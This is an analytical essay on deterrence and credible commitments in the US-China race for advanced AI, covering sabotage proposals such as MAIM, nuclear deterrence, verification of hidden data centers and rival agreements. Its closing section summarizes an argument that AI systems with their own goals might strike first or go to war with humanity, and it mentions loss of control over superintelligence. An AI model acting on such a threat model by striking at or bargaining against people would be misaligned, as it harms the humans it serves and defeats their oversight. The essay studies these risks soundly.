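A search that finds nothing can be reassuring without being conclusive, if it would probably have found something that was there. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has a hidden data center. If a search would find one 70% of the time but finds nothing, A should lower its estimate to about 7%. If the data center could be so small that the search would find it only 20% of the time, A should lower its estimate only to about 17%. A therefore needs to know how likely the search was to find a hidden data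 center.

This favors an early agreement. If states track every new chip from the start, they have to search for hidden ones only once. Each year of delay adds untracked chips and may reduce the number a violator needs.

### Conditions for a believable commitment

Someone making a commitment, or judging a rival's, can check it against these conditions:

- The side that keeps its word will be left alone and will receive what it was promised. Schelling's rule about threats requires this, and Iran's experience after 2018 shows what happens without it.
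- Neither side could gain more by striking first than the two would lose in a war. This is Fearon's preemption condition, and it depends on how many weapons would survive an attack.
- No single step changes the odds so much that a side would do better to take the benefit and stop. The last step needs something valuable to follow it.
- The penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain at the time when its maker will be strongest, and the maker can't escape it. Patell and Guest's discussion of escrow shows how hard this is if AI greatly increases its maker's wealth.
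- The promise also covers replacement weapons and later AI systems. Otherwise a state can keep its word about the old ones and still become just as dangerous.
- The rival would probably discover a breach in time to respond, including one at a site that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this condition to fail first for AI.
- What the rival learns by checking doesn't make an attack worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman's argument is that an agreement can fail on this condition even when both sides would have kept it.

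## Judging a live case, the race for advanced AI

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI, and American analysts openly discuss attacking data centers to stop a rival from winning. The United States is months ahead, according to Epoch AI. Historians still disagree about what Germany wanted in 1914, even though they can read the archives. Anyone judging this rivalry has much less evidence and has to reach a view before knowing how it ends.

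### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will act first against a rival's AI project, and that expecting this can keep the peace. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state about to build it alone would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A state that expected sabotage would not try to build superintelligence alone.

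Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically attacking data centers. To keep sabotage from growing into a wider war, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centers far from cities.

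IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will resort to sabotage if it expects this, and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim depends on the one before. If each is 70% likely given that the earlier ones are true, there is only about a 34% chance that all three are true.

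Debs and Monteiro's account of weapons programs follows this logic, and it too depends on each side being able to see what the other is building.

### Why the threat might fail

Critics doubt that AI projects are visible or vulnerable enough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised these objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. There is no obvious threshold for attacking, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A side that reached superintelligence before it was hit could also block the attack, so the threat might encourage both sides to race to get there first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the result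 could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks has since defended the proposal with Adam Khoja. It does have an answer to the objection about targets, because saboteurs can corrupt a training run without destroying every data center. The proposal also includes a danger sign, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors much faster than people could. But AI can take over research gradually, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

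Poor intelligence is a harder problem. Suppose that China, like B when it faced domination by A, attacks if it thinks the chance of American domination is above 10%. Suppose also that in any year there is a 5% chance that an American project is about to make domination possible. Chinese intelligence would notice 80% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 15% of the other years. After an alarm, China should put the chance at about 22%, so it would attack. Nearly four in five of its attacks would hit a project that posed no such danger. If false alarms occurred in only 1% of the other years, about one attack in five would be a mistake.

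The missing threshold also weakens the assurance that any threat needs, which is that the target will be spared if it complies. An American company might build an enormous data center just to serve its customers. If the US government can't tell which projects China would tolerate, it can't avoid sabotage by holding back, and it has more reason to hide its work and hurry.

Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sabotage would leave nuclear forces intact, so the victim would lose time and money but could still defend itself. That makes MAIM less dangerous than a balance in which each side could disarm the other, but sabotage is still risky because the victim would have to decide how to respond to an attack on its most valuable industry. Root's game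 also ends in mutual sabotage, but there it results from a failure to cooperate and isn't a way to keep the peace.

### Would advanced AI end nuclear deterrence?

The case for sabotage depends on what would happen to a state that waited. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would keep its most important protection even if its rival developed superintelligence first. To remove that protection, the rival would have to destroy all the weapons in one attack or stop any that survived.

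A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons and destroy them at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose a state has 60 such targets, and its rival has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the rival has only about a 55% chance of destroying them all. A single breakthrough that revealed every submarine would make the chances far from independent, but the defender could add decoys, hide some weapons in other ways or move them at random. Even a superintelligent system couldn't predict those moves if a general chose them by tossing a coin in private.

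Fearon expects a cyberattack on the weapons' command network to disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can protect against such an attack by disconnecting their most important systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. A perfect missile defense would be even harder to build than a disarming attack, and an enemy could avoid it by smuggling in small nuclear weapons the way criminals smuggle drugs.

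North Korea, for example, has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads and still hasn't persuaded its government to disarm. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI wouldn't allow a state to conquer a nuclear rival. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and the side that cares more may win.

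This argument relies on the limits of information and machinery, so rapid progress in AI since 2025 doesn't refute it. But it has important exceptions. Fearon's case is about conquering a nuclear state, not territory that matters less to it, so it doesn't rule out that AGI might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks this fanciful, and he takes no position on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to prevent a loss of control, which a secure nuclear arsenal does little to stop.

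### When leaders would be most likely to attack

Leaders act on what they expect AI to do, so a war over it could happen even if Fearon is right about the technology. In the same collection, Mueller points out that for war to happen, AI has to give leaders a reason to use force and deterrence has to fail. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

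But China might not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learned, and put the technology to better use. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to obtain. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that affect the risk of a preventive attack: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. According to their study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed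 forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

These variables fit the earlier power-shift test. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of prevailing over its rival now, but only a 10% chance once the rival has AGI. The prize is worth 1 a year, *d* is 0.9, and the state can get the whole prize this year if it waits. The table assumes that acting now would settle the contest permanently.

| Yearly cost of conflict to each side | Act now | Wait, if the rival later concedes the minimum | Wait, if the rival later concedes the maximum |
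|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.45 | 2.35 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

Acting is worthwhile in the first row whatever the rival would concede, and waiting is better in the last row. In the middle row, whether to act depends on how much the state expects its rival to concede. An open attack on a nuclear power could easily bring the attacker heavier losses than any in the table, so even a very large power shift may not justify one.

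Covert sabotage has much smaller downsides for the attacker, but the table exaggerates its value, since sabotage would probably delay a project rather than settle the contest. Mueller also expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter. Small attacks are harder to deter, partly because the victim may not know whom to punish. A covert attack could still lead to a larger war if the victim found out who was responsible.

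Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. One likely reason is that a state that already has AGI would have better means of attack. The state that gets AGI first is therefore a greater worry than many discussions of a desperate China suggest.

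Clark points out that officials may be more willing to attack if they come to understand how powerful AI might become. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but admits that its government has less influence over expectations than companies trying to attract investors do.

### Signals from Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. American officials might see this as a way to deter China, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States will deploy AI weapons before it is sure it can control them, and that China has less time than it thought.

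Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discusses direct attacks on China in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes thinks China could reach AGI first through a surprise breakthrough. He wants the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes, including strikes on data centers, could stop China from getting there first. Agencies would have to work out what evidence could justify a strike, which sites to hit, and how likely a strike would be to start a general war.

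The best argument for this planning is that without it, officials would first have to answer these questions in a crisis, when they might overlook the reasons not to strike. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that attacking data centers because of how China might someday use them would be "the height of recklessness".

Stokes's report isn't government policy, but Chinese officials have to guess how many people in Washington agree with it. They could respond by hiding or dispersing their data centers, which might then look like evidence of a secret program.

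Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China is secretly sprinting for AGI. Without any talk of strikes, they expect a sprinting China to hide its data centers 80% of the time and a cautious one to do so 20% of the time. If they discover hidden data centers, they should raise their estimate to about 31%. Once Americans discuss strikes openly, even a cautious China has a good reason to hide its data centers. If a sprinting China would now hide them 90% of the time and a cautious one 70%, the same discovery should raise the estimate only to 12.5%. Analysts who ignore the effect of American strike talk on China would still arrive at 31%, greatly overestimating the chance of a sprint.

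In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The conflict was already under way, so the attacks aren't evidence that a state would start a war to stop AGI. They do make it easier to believe Mueller's 2025 point that AI sites might come under attack in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. They also give both countries a reason unrelated to AGI to protect their data centers.

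China's public message has been calmer. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking find no fear that a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. Chinese experts tend to see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, China has little reason to attack now, though a sudden American breakthrough could change its view.

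*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at the summit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Mills describes a more modest outcome, in which they would continue their AI dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. They made no binding agreement, and President Donald Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is".

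Even a simple communication channel could help after an ambiguous event. If a Chinese training run failed, for example, American officials could deny sabotage before China retaliated. A guilty government would deny it too, so the channel would be more useful if both sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to share.

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name could help them recognize a common danger, but it also encourages the belief that whoever wins the race will gain a decisive advantage. Burdette and Demelash associate that belief with the highest risk of attack.

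### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Kreps argues that a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one, because each country would spend years unsure what the other could do and where its limits were. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is even harder to observe than missiles, because much of it is in code and data.

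Kreps therefore favors moving quickly and openly. Governments and companies could publish test results and disclose roughly how much computing power they use without revealing their models. She also hopes AGI could help governments anticipate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Companies were giving outsiders only days or weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage attributes part of this change to competition.

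Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as automated trading contributed to the stock market crash of May 2010. A hotline might be too slow to stop such a war unless governments had prepared for one. If the military balance could change within weeks, a government might think it had no time to check whether its fears were justified.

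The disagreement is partly about how much hurrying increases the yearly risk. Suppose a slow approach takes ten years, with a 3% chance of a disastrous crisis each year. The total risk is about 26%. If hurrying cuts the period to four years but doubles the yearly risk to 6%, the total falls to about 22%. If it triples the yearly risk to 9%, the total rises to about 31%. In this example, hurrying is safer only if the yearly risk stays below about 7.3%.

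Brundage's argument looks stronger, because Kreps's plan needs openness as well as speed. She concedes that a country that discloses its progress may fall behind one that doesn't, and a race makes this worse. Kreps also assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and progress since then has been much closer to his forecast. If the ambiguous period is already short, speeding up saves less time, but the openness Kreps recommends would be useful at any pace.

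### Which commitments are on offer

The main proposals differ in what each side would have to believe about the other.

| Proposal | What a rival would have to believe | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage any bid for dominance | Holding back will keep its own projects safe | False alarms or a secret sprint |
| Promise not to attack AI projects, and make them hard to destroy | No sudden, decisive lead is coming | A sudden breakthrough |
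| Ride out the transition | Very little | High costs, or defenses that look like preparations for attack |
| Don't build superintelligence | Nobody is building it in secret | Hidden data centers |

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the promise would do little by itself because the two countries barely trust each other, so he combines it with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Each country would disperse and defend its AI industry, and prepare its society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and pathogens. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium.

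Resilience makes the promise easier to believe. If dispersing the data centers cut an attack's chance of success from 100% to 25%, China's limit would rise from 10% to 40%. China would then keep its promise even after an alarm that raised its estimate to 22%.

But resilience would also protect a project that really was about to make its owner dominant, and this is the best argument for MAIM. As Mueller notes, a country can't make its AI industry as safe as possible and also leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will force a rival to strike or submit. He grants that a clear threshold would change the situation.

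*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that doesn't depend on a promise from China. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and to keep as many options open as possible.

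Like a secure second strike, this requires no trust in the other country. But weapons that counter a rival's weapons are more ambiguous than dispersed data centers, because they could also help an attacker survive retaliation. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist costly protection unless they believe they need it.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against building superintelligence. They argue that the decisive military advantage it would give its owner is a reason both to race and not to race. A rival that expected this advantage might attack first. The winner might lose control of its system, or the people who controlled it might use it to overturn democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a "trust dilemma", in effect an assurance game.

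The great advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to rely on an all-powerful winner to show restraint, which Patell and Guest found hard to guarantee. It also addresses the shared catastrophe in Tan's model before either side is ready to deploy. But it works only if both governments think the danger is large, and Trump's remark after the summit suggests that he doesn't think it calls for new rules. Each would also need to verify that the other had no hidden project, which neither can yet do.

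A promise not to attack, backed by dispersed data centers, therefore looks like the most believable commitment available now. Each government could begin protecting its own industry without waiting for the other, and would then have less reason to fear a broken promise. This commitment would reduce the danger of a war over AI but do little to stop either country from deploying an unsafe system. An agreement not to build superintelligence would address both dangers if each country could verify that the other was complying, so there is a good case for developing inspections in the meantime.

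### If the rival is an AI system

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between humans and AI systems. He argues that both of Fearon's main causes of war would be especially likely. People find it hard to measure an AI system's abilities or understand its reasoning, so the two sides could disagree about who would win. A sudden jump in the system's abilities could also make today's bargain worthless, which would give people a reason to act while they still could and the system a reason to act first. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at obvious points, such as a river or a border, but people and AI systems might not recognize the same ones. Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, designing AI systems to be more like people, and letting them take part in democratic institutions.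 His argument applies only to systems that have their own goals and can bargain over them. Capping such a system's abilities could reassure people, much as slower growth in a rival can reassure a declining state, as long as people could verify that the system was keeping to the cap.
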